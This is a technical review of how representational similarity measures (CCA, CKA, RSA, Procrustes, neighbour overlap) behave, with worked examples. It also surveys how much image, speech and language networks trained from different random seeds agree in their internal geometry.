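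Aligned cosine similarity first finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes ‖XQ − Y‖ (the orthogonal Procrustes problem). It then averages the cosine between each item's aligned vector and its vector in the other run. Here the best Q leaves the first rectangle where it is. The cat's two vectors have dot product 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and lengths 1.118 and 0.559, so their cosine is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.80. The other animals have the same cosine by symmetry, so the average is also 0.80.

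A related score, the squared Procrustes distance, takes the lengths of the vectors into account. It is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values (for these diagonal matrices, the sum of the diagonal entries). Here it equals 5 + 1.25 − 4 = 2.25. After alignment, each of the four animals is 0.75 away from its counterpart, and the squares of those distances add up to 4 × 0.75² = 2.25.

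The standard method in neuroscience is to correlate two RDMs, which is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). It lists the distance between every pair of items in each run and correlates the two lists. The first run's distances are 1, 2 and 2.236, each occurring twice, and the flattened run's are 1, 0.5 and 1.118. Subtracting each run's mean leaves (−0.745, 0.255, 0.491) and (0.127, −0.373, 0.245). The products of matching entries sum to −0.069, and dividing by √(0.861 × 0.215) gives a Pearson correlation of −0.16. Mehrer and colleagues square this correlation and call the result representational consistency, which is 0.03 here.

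Distance correlation starts from the same two tables of distances. It subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds back the overall mean, and combines the resulting tables A and B:

√( Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √( Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ² ) ).

The rows of the example are alike, so the cat's row is enough to compute the ratio. That row becomes (−1.309, −0.309, 0.691, 0.927) in the first run and (−0.655, 0.345, −0.155, 0.464) in the flattened one. The ratio is 1.073 / √(3.146 × 0.786) = 0.682, and its square root is 0.83.

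The same distances give a distance correlation of 0.83 but an RSA score of −0.16, mostly because the two measures treat the diagonals of the distance tables differently. Diagonal entries are always zero, so they agree in any two runs. RSA leaves them out, while distance correlation includes them, and with four items they provide 80% of its numerator.

The k-nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity takes each item's k nearest neighbours in the two runs, N and N′, computes |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, and averages over the items. With k = 1 the score for the animals is 0, because every animal has a new nearest neighbour. With k = 2 it is 1, because each animal has the same two nearest neighbours in both runs (for the cat, the dog and the lion). When the neighbour lists overlap only partly, the Jaccard similarity is lower than the share of neighbours in common. For example, two lists of ten with five names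 in common share half their entries, but their Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Question it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean correlation) | any invertible linear map | Can a linear map turn one embedding into the other? | 1 |
| Distance correlation | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Do the two sets of distances depend on each other at all? | 0.83 |
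| Aligned cosine | rotation, reflection, the length of each vector | After the best rotation, do the vectors point the same way? | 0.80 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Do the directions with most variance arrange the items alike? | 0.47 |
| Nearest-neighbour Jaccard (k = 1) | anything that keeps each nearest neighbour in place | Do items keep their nearest neighbour? | 0 |
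| Correlation of RDMs (Pearson) | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Are pairs that are far apart in one run far apart in the other? | −0.16 |

Whether two runs count as similar therefore depends on which changes a measure ignores. CCA correctly gives a perfect score because a linear map connects the rectangles, but that score doesn't show which animals are close together. Distance correlation, CKA and the RDM correlation all ignore the same changes, yet they give 0.83, 0.47 and −0.16 because they weight the pairs of items differently.

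Smaller choices matter too. Correlating the ranks of the six distances instead of their values changes the result from −0.16 to 0.50, because the diagonals are the longest distances in both runs. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) shows this with real networks. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes measure gave similar rankings of 27 representations, but the rankings stopped agreeing when a choice that the measures leave open was changed, such as the type of distance in the RDM.

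### Recognizing the same layer in two runs

CCA was popular in early comparisons of networks, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that it cannot distinguish embeddings from sufficiently wide layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are items, and the items' vectors are linearly independent, any measure that, like CCA, is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives all such embeddings the same score. When the numbers of units and items are equal, X and X′ are square invertible matrices, and X′ = X(X⁻¹X′), so each is a linear map of the other whatever the networks have learned. Convolutional image networks often have more units in a layer than there are training images.

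One test of the measures used ten image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same ten-layer design but different initial weights. For each layer of one network, a measure should rate the layer at the same depth in another network as the most similar. Guessing would pick the right layer about one time in ten.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
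| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of the layer's activity, but this helped little in this test. When the researchers repeated the test on transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every measure identified the right layer far more often than chance, so part of CCA's failure seems to come from the shape of convolutional networks.

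Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a similar test on five pairs of 12-layer BERT models that differed in their pretraining seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10, while Procrustes distance could distinguish it only from layers four or five layers away.

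But a measure can also pass this test by being insensitive. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components (the directions of variation in the data) of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They recorded how many they had to delete before the distance from the original layer exceeded the ordinary distance between two seeds. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to predict whether film reviews were positive. With the full layer, its accuracy was 80%.

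| Measure | Components deleted before the damage exceeds the seed difference | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing gives 50%, so CKA failed to reflect most of the loss. This happens because CKA gives far more weight to directions along which items spread widely. If items spread a tenth as far along one direction as along the main one, that direction contributes a ten-thousandth as much to ‖XᵀX‖², and a hundredth as much to the squared lengths in the Procrustes distance. Two runs can therefore have a CKA close to 1 and still disagree in every direction except the few with the widest spread.

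Both tests assume that a change of seed is unimportant, which isn't always true. Ding and colleagues also tested whether the distance between two models predicts how differently they behave. They used 100 BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed and whose accuracy on deliberately misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Although they computed the distances on ordinary sentences, the rank correlation between distance and difference in accuracy was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. So some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed reflected real differences in behavior.

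The result did not hold in harder cases. When both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.24. For 100 image networks tested on distorted pictures, they were about 0.05. Procrustes distance did best on average across all the language tests, by a small margin.

### Agreement that comes from the inputs

Two networks can also agree because they receive the same data. Photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar vectors in the early layers of any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, call the similarity among the inputs a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related. They showed the effect with 20 CIFAR-10 images and the first layer of an 18-layer image network. The CKA was 0.99 between two networks whose weights they had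 scrambled with random noise, but only 0.95 between a trained network and its own fine-tuned copy.

Their correction works on the table K of dot products between items:

1. Compute the same table K⁰ for the raw inputs, for example from the pixels.
2. Find the number α that makes K − αK⁰ as small as possible, which is ordinary linear regression.
3. Subtract αK⁰ from K, and do the same for the other network.
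4. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the results, because CKA needs valid tables of dot products, and compute CKA as usual.

The corrected score was 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained pair. It ignores the same transformations as ordinary CKA.

Cui and colleagues ran a larger test of whether the measures could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones in each of eight successive blocks of layers. In the fourth block, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks, while the corrected version identified all of them. From the fifth block on, both versions identified almost none. The correction therefore helps mainly in shallow layers, where the pixels have the most influence.

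Whether to subtract the agreement that two embeddings inherit from the pixels depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to use the distances wants to know whether they will be the same after retraining, so this agreement should count. To find out whether two runs learned the same thing, one should subtract it, because untrained networks have it too.

### High scores from few items and many dimensions

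Unrelated embeddings can get a high CKA by chance. In the four-animal example, CKA averages 0.49 over all 24 ways of ordering the flattened run's labels. The true order scored 0.47, so a score that looks like moderate agreement is about what random labels would give.

The average over all shuffles is exactly √(γ_X γ_Y) / (n − 1), where n is the number of items and γ is the effective number of dimensions of each embedding. This is γ = (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the embedding's principal components. Both rectangles have γ = 25/17 = 1.47, so the average is 1.47 / 3 = 0.49. When an embedding's variance spreads over many directions, this chance level is small only if there are many more items than dimensions.

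Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the CKA of purely random data. If both matrices have P columns and n items, it simplifies to P / (P + n + 1). Two random embeddings with 768 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.88 on 100 items, 0.43 on 1,000 and 0.07 on 10,000. The researchers confirmed the effect by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others of up to 250,000 columns, and CKA rose towards its maximum of 1 as the number of columns grew. When they compared image networks with brain recordings, shuffling the recordings so that each was matched with the wrong picture hardly lowered the score.

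The bias comes from the diagonal, as it did for distance correlation. CKA's numerator includes each item's dot product with itself, which is always positive and so always pushes the score up. A corrected version sets the diagonals of the two dot-product tables to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and replaces the numerator by

[ Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σ K̃ᵢⱼ)(Σ L̃ᵢⱼ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2 / (n − 2)) Σ kᵢlᵢ ] / (n(n − 3)),

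where kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of row i in the two tables. The extra terms make up for the centring. The same formula, applied to each run paired with itself, replaces the two factors in the denominator. For the rectangles the bracket is 0.4375 + 1.0417 − 1.5625 = −0.083, and the debiased CKA is −0.083 / √(8.667 × 0.542) = −0.04. Debiased CKA can be negative, unlike the original, and it is close to zero for unrelated embeddings. Murphy and colleagues found that it was zero for random and for shuffled data, and that a small positive score remained for one of the two types of brain recording. They note that Kornblith and colleagues had already recommended the correction in an updated version of their paper, but that uncorrected scores continued to appear.

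Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the correction makes the score too low when a researcher records only some of the units. If two identical populations have an effective dimension of 200 and the researcher samples 200 units from each, the corrected CKA is about 0.5 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues derive a further correction for this. The problem matters mostly for brain recordings, because an engineer can read every unit of a trained network.

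In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that CKA and the squared Procrustes distance have no unbiased estimators. CKA is a ratio, and the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. They propose using the distance between the two centred tables of dot products, without dividing by their sizes, and give an unbiased estimator for its square. The estimator's error shrinks as the number of items and units grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complicated the inputs are. The drawback is that uniformly enlarging one embedding now counts as a difference.

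In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer a remedy that works for any measure. They shuffle the items of one embedding 200 times, compute the score each time, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), where s is the raw score, or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.09.

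They also calibrate the common shortcut of comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the best match. The maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, so deep networks look more alike because they have more pairs of layers to compare. They correct for this by also taking the maximum over all layer pairs in each shuffle.

Calibration weakened some of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the embeddings of different models become more alike as the models improve, even between image and language models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 model pairs. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the quality of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the share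 of common nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

Neighbour measures have a much lower chance level, which for the plain share of common neighbours is k / (n − 1) on average. With ten neighbours (k) and 1,024 items (n), that is about 0.01, whatever the number of dimensions. However, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that neighbour scores are noisy on small data sets and depend on k, and uses them only to back up debiased CKA.

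### Which measure researchers use now

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest current benchmark of similarity measures, covering 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven data sets of images, text and graphs. Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so its six tests use substitutes. Two take ten models that differ only in their seed and check whether less similar models differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three use groups of models trained differently, for instance on correct and on random labels, and check whether models resemble their own group more than the others. The last checks whether layers are less similar the farther apart they are.

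No measure performed best across language, images and graphs. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The researchers recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models, neighbour-based measures for graphs, and Jaccard similarity for image networks, where it had rarely been used. Measures based on CCA generally did worse.

The scores also correlate only loosely with differences between seeds. In the paper's detailed example, the correlation between CKA and the difference in predictions was 0.58 for a graph network, 0.48 for BERT and 0.30 for an image network. Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of measure. Two versions of the Procrustes distance, differing only in whether they first scale both embeddings to the same size, had correlations of 0.63 and −0.18 on the graph network.

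Developers of new measures now test them on this benchmark and on the one by Ding and colleagues, as *From Layers to Networks* (2026) does. Other evaluations test different abilities and rank the measures differently. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well measures separate pairs of models from the same family from pairs of different families. RSA scored 0.93, Procrustes 0.90 and a linear regression from one model to the other 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The more freely a measure can transform one embedding before comparing it with the other, the less well it separates families. RSA did not stand out in the ReSi tests, which include many comparisons between seeds, so a measure that separates families well is not necessarily good at detecting what a seed changes.

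For global comparisons, debiased CKA with a shuffled control has largely replaced CCA and uncorrected CKA in careful work. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), a typical example, uses 25,000 items for embeddings of 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions and reports debiased scores of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs.

When people use the distances in an embedding, a global score isn't enough, because it can be high even when neighbours change. Schumacher and colleagues therefore report aligned cosine and distance correlation for overall shape, and two neighbour measures for local structure.

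## How much do image and language networks differ when only the seed changes?

Mehrer and colleagues found in 2020 that two runs of an image classifier can have almost the same accuracy but share less than half of the variation in their representational distances. Several later studies of image, speech and language networks start from this experiment or repeat part of it.

### Ten runs of one image network

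In their main experiment, Mehrer and colleagues trained All-CNN-C, a nine-layer image network, ten times on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They changed only the initial weights and kept the images in the same order. The accuracies ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%.

They then passed the same 1,000 test images, 100 from each of the ten categories, through all ten networks and built an RDM for every layer of every network. They measured the distance between two images as 1 minus the correlation between their vectors, which neuroscientists call the correlation distance. For each of the 45 pairs of networks, they computed the representational consistency, which is the share of the variation in one network's distances that the other network's distances account for.

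The first layers of the ten networks were very similar, but consistency fell with depth, to 44% in the last layer. In All-CNN-7, a second design with seven wider layers, it fell to 71%, with accuracies between 77.6% and 79.0%. Wider networks also agreed more in the artificial task that Nielsen and colleagues used, but width may not be the reason here, because the two designs also differ in other ways, including training algorithm and filter size.

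Both designs are small, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Mehrer and colleagues therefore also trained ten copies on ImageNet of AlexNet, a larger network that neuroscientists often compare with brain recordings. Consistency was lowest, at 62%, in the first fully connected layer and rose to 84% in the second-to-last layer, so disagreement between runs isn't always greatest in the deepest layers.

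To judge how large these differences are, the researchers gave both networks in each pair the same initial weights but trained them on different halves of the CIFAR-10 training images. Changing the images reduced consistency about as much as changing the initial weights did. In the later layers of All-CNN-C, neighbouring layers of one network were more alike than the same layer in two networks.

### Categories agree, individual images do not

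Two classifiers trained from different seeds can differ in where they place whole categories, such as cats relative to dogs and trucks, or in how they arrange the images within each category. To separate these two kinds of difference, Mehrer and colleagues averaged the vectors of the 100 images in each category and measured the 45 distances between the ten category centres. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, the consistency of these distances across seeds was 0.88, compared with 0.44 for the distances between individual images.

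Averages are less noisy than single images, so averaging alone could explain some of this gain. As a control, the researchers compared the centres of ten random groups of images. The 95% interval for the consistency of these centres ran from 0.14 to 0.81, below the figure for real categories.

Consistency fell with depth about as much for distances between images of the same category as it did for the full RDM. But these pairs make up only 49,500 of the 499,500 distances. The distance between a particular cat and a particular truck probably also varies between runs, because it depends on where each image sits within its own category.

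The result fits the training loss, which pushes a classifier to tell cats from everything else but does little to determine which cats lie close together. Mehrer and colleagues measured how tightly a layer groups its categories with a clustering index, (across − within) / (across + within), where "across" is the average distance between images of different categories and "within" is the average for images of the same category. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the index is 0.5. Over the layers of All-CNN-C, this index had a correlation of −0.92 with consistency, so layers that separated the categories better tended to differ more between runs. Both quantities change steadily with depth, though, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

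The finding means that a claim like "cats are closer to dogs than to trucks" will probably hold in another training run, but a claim that one cat photograph is closer than another to a given dog photograph is much less likely to hold.

### What changes the size of the disagreement

The measured consistency depends on the choice of distance. Mehrer and colleagues repeated the analysis with cosine distance, with Euclidean (straight-line) distance, with Euclidean distance after scaling every vector to length 1, and with the difference between the vectors' lengths. Consistency fell with depth in every case, but Euclidean distance gave the highest consistency, at 0.74 for individual images and 0.95 for category centres in the last layer. They attribute this partly to the overall strength of a network's response, which affects Euclidean distances and can mask finer differences in pattern.

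Correlation distance can also change when two runs differ only by a rotation, because it subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's entries, and rotating an embedding changes this average. First subtracting each unit's mean response over all the images raised consistency only a little. Consistency also fell with depth under cosine distance, which stays the same under any rotation about the origin, so harmless rotations explain at most a small part of the disagreement.

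Dropout made the runs more alike. The researchers trained ten networks at each of nine dropout rates from 0 to 0.8. Consistency in the last layer was highest, at 64.7%, when training switched off 60% of the units. It reached 67.8% when they also applied dropout to the finished networks, computed ten RDMs per network with different units switched off, and averaged them, which still left about a third of the variation unshared. Dropout packed the images more tightly around their category centres, and because the centres agree between runs, the distances agreed better as well. At a rate of 0.8 the images clustered even more tightly, but the consistency of the centres dropped to 0.74 and overall consistency fell too.

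Consistency between runs was high after the first pass through the data and declined as accuracy rose (the correlation between the two over training was −0.91). From about the 50th of 350 passes, each network's arrangement was fairly stable but still differed from the others', so longer training would not have made the runs more alike.

### Vision studies before and since

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks modelled on AlexNet from different initial weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose responses correlated most with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Some features thus appeared in every network, while others appeared in only one.

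Li and colleagues also found that groups of units could match where single units didn't. For example, one network might use six units to represent the variation among faces, and another might use five. The two groups would describe the same features of a face with different coordinates. This is close to the distinction between coordinates and arrangement, but they looked for matching units and subspaces and did not compare distances.

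Chen and Bonner (2023) reported that vision networks trained from different initial weights share some dimensions almost perfectly and others not at all. Their 2024 paper, *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, shows how this disagreement limits comparisons with brains. If r_xx is the agreement between runs of a model and r_yy the agreement between repeated brain recordings, the highest correlation one can expect between model and brain is √(r_xx · r_yy). With r_xx = 0.6 and r_yy = 0.5, that limit is 0.55. A researcher who allowed only for noise in the recordings would set the limit at √0.5, or 0.71, and could blame the model's design for a shortfall caused by its seed.

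Some of the agreement between runs doesn't depend on the training labels. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) reports similar encodings over a range of layers in two ImageNet networks with different initial weights. Two networks trained on the same images with different sets of random labels also resembled each other, up to the fifth layer. Networks trained on true labels resembled those trained on random labels only weakly, so the labels matter too.

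*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also included untrained networks. On its scale of how widely models share a dimension, untrained networks scored 0.22 among themselves, and random noise scored 0.03. The dimensions that the untrained networks shared were very different from those of trained networks. A similarity score between two seeds is therefore easier to interpret next to the score for two untrained networks of the same design.

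### Speech and language models

The training objective can change how much seeds disagree, even when the data and the network stay the same. Abdullah and Klakow (2023), in *Analyzing the Representational Geometry of Acoustic Word Embeddings*, trained 48 networks to turn recordings of spoken words into vectors. They used six seeds for each combination of four objectives and two designs, recurrent (reading the sound step by step) and convolutional (scanning it with filters). Seeds within each combination performed about equally well.

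Three of the objectives trained the network to reconstruct either a recording or the word's sequence of speech sounds from the vector. For these, the average CKA between seeds was above 0.87. The fourth, a contrastive objective, pulled recordings of the same word together and pushed other words away. It gave the best word recognition but the lowest agreement, with a CKA of 0.61 for recurrent networks and 0.74 for convolutional ones. Mehrer and colleagues found a similar pattern across layers, where stronger grouping went with more disagreement.

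Untrained speech networks had a CKA of 0.98 with one another. Their vectors varied along very few directions, and CKA depends mostly on the directions with the widest spread. The near-perfect agreement may therefore mean only that all the networks passed on one strong property of the sound. Abdullah and Klakow argue that the narrow spread can't explain their scores because CKA works with similarities between items, but those similarities also depend on the directions with the widest spread.

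Seeds agree about as much in language models as in image networks. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, trained small two-layer GPT models on an artificial language and compared them with brain scans of 102 adults who were learning it. Each model learned either to predict the next word, to judge whether a sentence was grammatical with the correct answer as feedback, or to make the same judgement using rewards. The researchers trained ten seeds for each objective and correlated the RDMs between seeds.

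They reported correlations, while Mehrer and colleagues reported squared correlations. The table puts both on the same scale, but the conversions are approximate because the square of an average differs slightly from the average of the squares.

| Network | Correlation between RDMs | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C, last layer | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| All-CNN-7, least consistent layer | 0.84 | 0.71 |
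| AlexNet, least consistent layer | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| GPT, next-word prediction | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| GPT, feedback | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
| GPT, reward | 0.70 to 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.54 |

Yang and colleagues call their networks' internal geometry reproducible, while Mehrer and colleagues describe theirs as differing substantially. The numbers overlap, so much of the contrast is in the wording, and either description can be fair depending on the comparison. GPT models trained on the same objective with different seeds agreed far better than models trained on different objectives, since the correlation between the prediction and feedback models was only about 0.08. But with 50% shared variation, an individual distance can still change a lot.

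The GPT study also shows how such differences can affect a scientific conclusion. The researchers mapped where in the brain the pattern of distances resembled each model's. Maps from two seeds of the prediction model correlated at about 0.86 on average. For the feedback model, the average was 0.11 in one layer and 0.13 in the other, although its RDMs had agreed better between seeds than the prediction model's. A match with the brain may depend on a small part of the variation in the distances, and that part can change while the rest stays the same. Yang and colleagues therefore advise caution about where in the brain the feedback model matches.

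### How much depends on the training text

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, using five seeds for each of five kinds of text. Agreement between seeds, measured on English sentences from a brain-imaging study, depended strongly on the training text. The figures below are averages over the upper eight layers.

| Training text | CKA between seeds |
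|---|---|
| Simple English stories | 0.90 |
| Machine code | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly | 0.69 |
| None (untrained) | 0.67 |

A CKA of 0.69 is only slightly higher than the 0.67 that two untrained networks scored. That baseline comes from a single pair, and a good deal of it is due to chance. With 243 sentences and the 62 to 83 effective dimensions that Parra measured in untrained models, uncorrected CKA would average between 0.26 and 0.34 for shuffled sentences. For the English-trained models, which have about 26 effective dimensions, the chance level is about 0.11. Their 0.90 is therefore further above the baseline than the raw difference suggests.

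The machine-code models had only two or three effective dimensions when processing English. Two runs can easily agree on so few dimensions, and Parra warns against taking their agreement as evidence of a brain-like representation. The models trained on stories were the only ones tested on sentences that resembled their training text, which may be one reason they agreed most across seeds.

Training increased agreement here but reduced it in the speech networks. One likely reason is that an untrained speech network preserves similarities among the recordings, just as an untrained image network preserves similarities among images' pixels. A language model starts with a random vector for every word, so before training "cat" and "dog" are no more similar than any other two words.

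### Different answers from equally good runs

Researchers can now study the effects of seeds in language models without training the models themselves. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 copies of BERT that differ in their initial weights and the order of the training examples, so that researchers can separate the effects of BERT's design from the quirks of one trained copy. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) does the same for GPT-style models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It provides ten seeds per size and about 7,000 checkpoints in total, saved at different points in training. Its seeds also change which texts end up together in a training sequence.

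Accuracy on multiple-choice tests varied little between these seeds, but the individual answers varied more. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was about 0.7 early in training, probably because all the models were still giving the same wrong default answer, and later settled at about 0.5. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

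In two of the 50 runs, both of the largest size, the loss suddenly jumped during training and accuracy fell well below that of the other eight seeds of that size. Anyone who had trained only one of those two would have had a misleading picture of the design.

van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations stay similar across seeds. Their evidence is that a simple classifier could recover seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and names, about equally well from every seed. They also measured the angle between two sets of these classifiers, but the two sets came from successive checkpoints of the same run. Equal recovery says little about distances, because a linear map can stretch an embedding and leave the information just as easy to extract.

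Image networks differ in their answers too. In *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025) trained one copy of each design per participant in three perception experiments, which had 36, 60 and 20 participants. The tasks involved recognizing objects, digits and the tilt of a striped pattern. They compared the copies image by image on accuracy, confidence, response bias and reaction time. Average correlations between copies ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on the measure. Some copies were reliably better than others on new images, or consistently favoured certain answers.

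*Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* uses the digit task with 60 people and reports that particular copies consistently resembled particular people. A copy that matched someone's accuracy pattern also tended to match that person's confidence and response times, and using these matches improved predictions of individual answers. Neither of these two studies compared distances, so they show that seeds affect behaviour but not that differences in arrangement are the cause.

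### Structure that four seeds share

Some studies find strong agreement between seeds. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another. They used four seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data.

The researchers compared vectors of susceptibilities rather than the model's ordinary embeddings. To get these, they made small random changes to each head's weights and measured how the loss on one particular next word moved together with the loss on text in general. Each word in its context gets 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and two words are close together if changes to the heads affect them in similar ways. The researchers then plotted 260,000 of these vectors in two dimensions with UMAP, which keeps near neighbours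 together but distorts larger distances.

The plots from the four runs looked very similar. Word beginnings, word endings, brackets and repeated pairs of words took up similar places in each, and all four had a protruding group of spaces that followed other spaces. However, the attention heads that complete a repeated pair differed between runs. They were heads 6 and 7 of the second layer in one run, head 0 in another, head 6 in a third, and heads 1 and 3 in the fourth.

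A change in which head performs a function is like a reordering of units and does not alter any distance. The similarity of the four plots is evidence of shared structure, but Wang and colleagues judged it mainly by eye and from averages for each type of word. In the run they studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation, so runs could look alike even if they shared little besides that direction. The runs also developed differently, with the group of spaces separating from the rest during training in only two of the four.

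### Do better models converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that models become more alike as they improve (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis), but this covers models that differ in much more than their seed. As the previous section described, Gröger and colleagues still found this trend after correcting for chance, mainly in shared nearest neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models that share neighbours agree on the distances to them. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs showed no alignment after the correction. They therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other. The same pattern appeared between video and language models, although only the larger video models showed the rise in shared neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also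 describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap.

That leaves open whether the agreement is local or covers relations of any length. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For n items the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

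This score also rose with the models' capability after correction for chance. When the researchers gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed, the scores fell and the trend flattened, for neighbours and for spanning trees alike. They weighted each shared link by

exp( −|log d − log d′| / τ ),

where d and d′ are its lengths in the two models, after dividing each model's distances by their 90th percentile. The number τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. At their strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, even a difference of one part in ten thousand reduces the weight to 0.37. Few measurements of anything would pass such a test, so the result there says little about whether distances agree well enough to be useful.

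The spanning tree is also less global than it sounds. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. A rise in the overlap of two trees could therefore come largely from the same local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the convergence claim to brains. If brains and good models approach the same representation, larger models should match brain recordings better, as should models trained on more tasks or on several types of input. Tests of this prediction need untrained models as a baseline. On one of the reading datasets that Parra used, English-trained models averaged 0.122 at predicting brain activity, but untrained models already scored 0.064. The tests also need several seeds, because the feedback model's brain maps changed so much from run to run.

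### Whether the two bodies of evidence measure the same thing

Studies that emphasize disagreement between networks mostly do not contradict those that report convergence. The former usually compare runs of one design and measure how well all the distances match. The convergence studies compare models that differ in many ways at once and test whether agreement rises with capability.

| Study | What differs between the networks | What the study compares | Result |
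|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrer and colleagues | initial weights | distances between images | 44% and 71% of variation shared in two small designs |
| Mehrer and colleagues | initial weights | distances between category centres | 88% shared |
| Yang and colleagues | seed | distances in an artificial language | correlations of 0.70 to 0.78 |
| van der Wal and colleagues | seed | individual answers | κ of about 0.5 |
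| Wang and colleagues | seed | places of word types in a plot | very similar by eye |
| Gröger and colleagues | design, data, size and type of input | neighbours and distances | neighbours increasingly shared, distances not |

A trend can also be strong while agreement is low. If the share of common neighbours between two models rose from 0.05 to 0.20 as they improved, the trend would be clear and far above chance, but 80% of the neighbours would still differ.

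The findings seem to conflict. Networks trained from different seeds agreed on the large-scale arrangement of categories but not on the fine detail. Different models agreed on near neighbours, with little agreement on the global measures. The choice of items may explain much of this. Mehrer and colleagues used 100 pictures from each of ten categories, so a picture's nearest neighbours mostly come from its own category, and choosing among them depends on fine detail. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 varied pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. In that set, an item's nearest neighbours may be the few others on a related subject, and finding them is closer to recognizing a category. So whether a relation counts as local or global depends on the set of items.

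The seed studies of image and language networks above did not count shared neighbours, so they don't show how often an item's nearest neighbour stays the same after retraining.

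## Do nearest neighbours in word and graph embeddings survive retraining?

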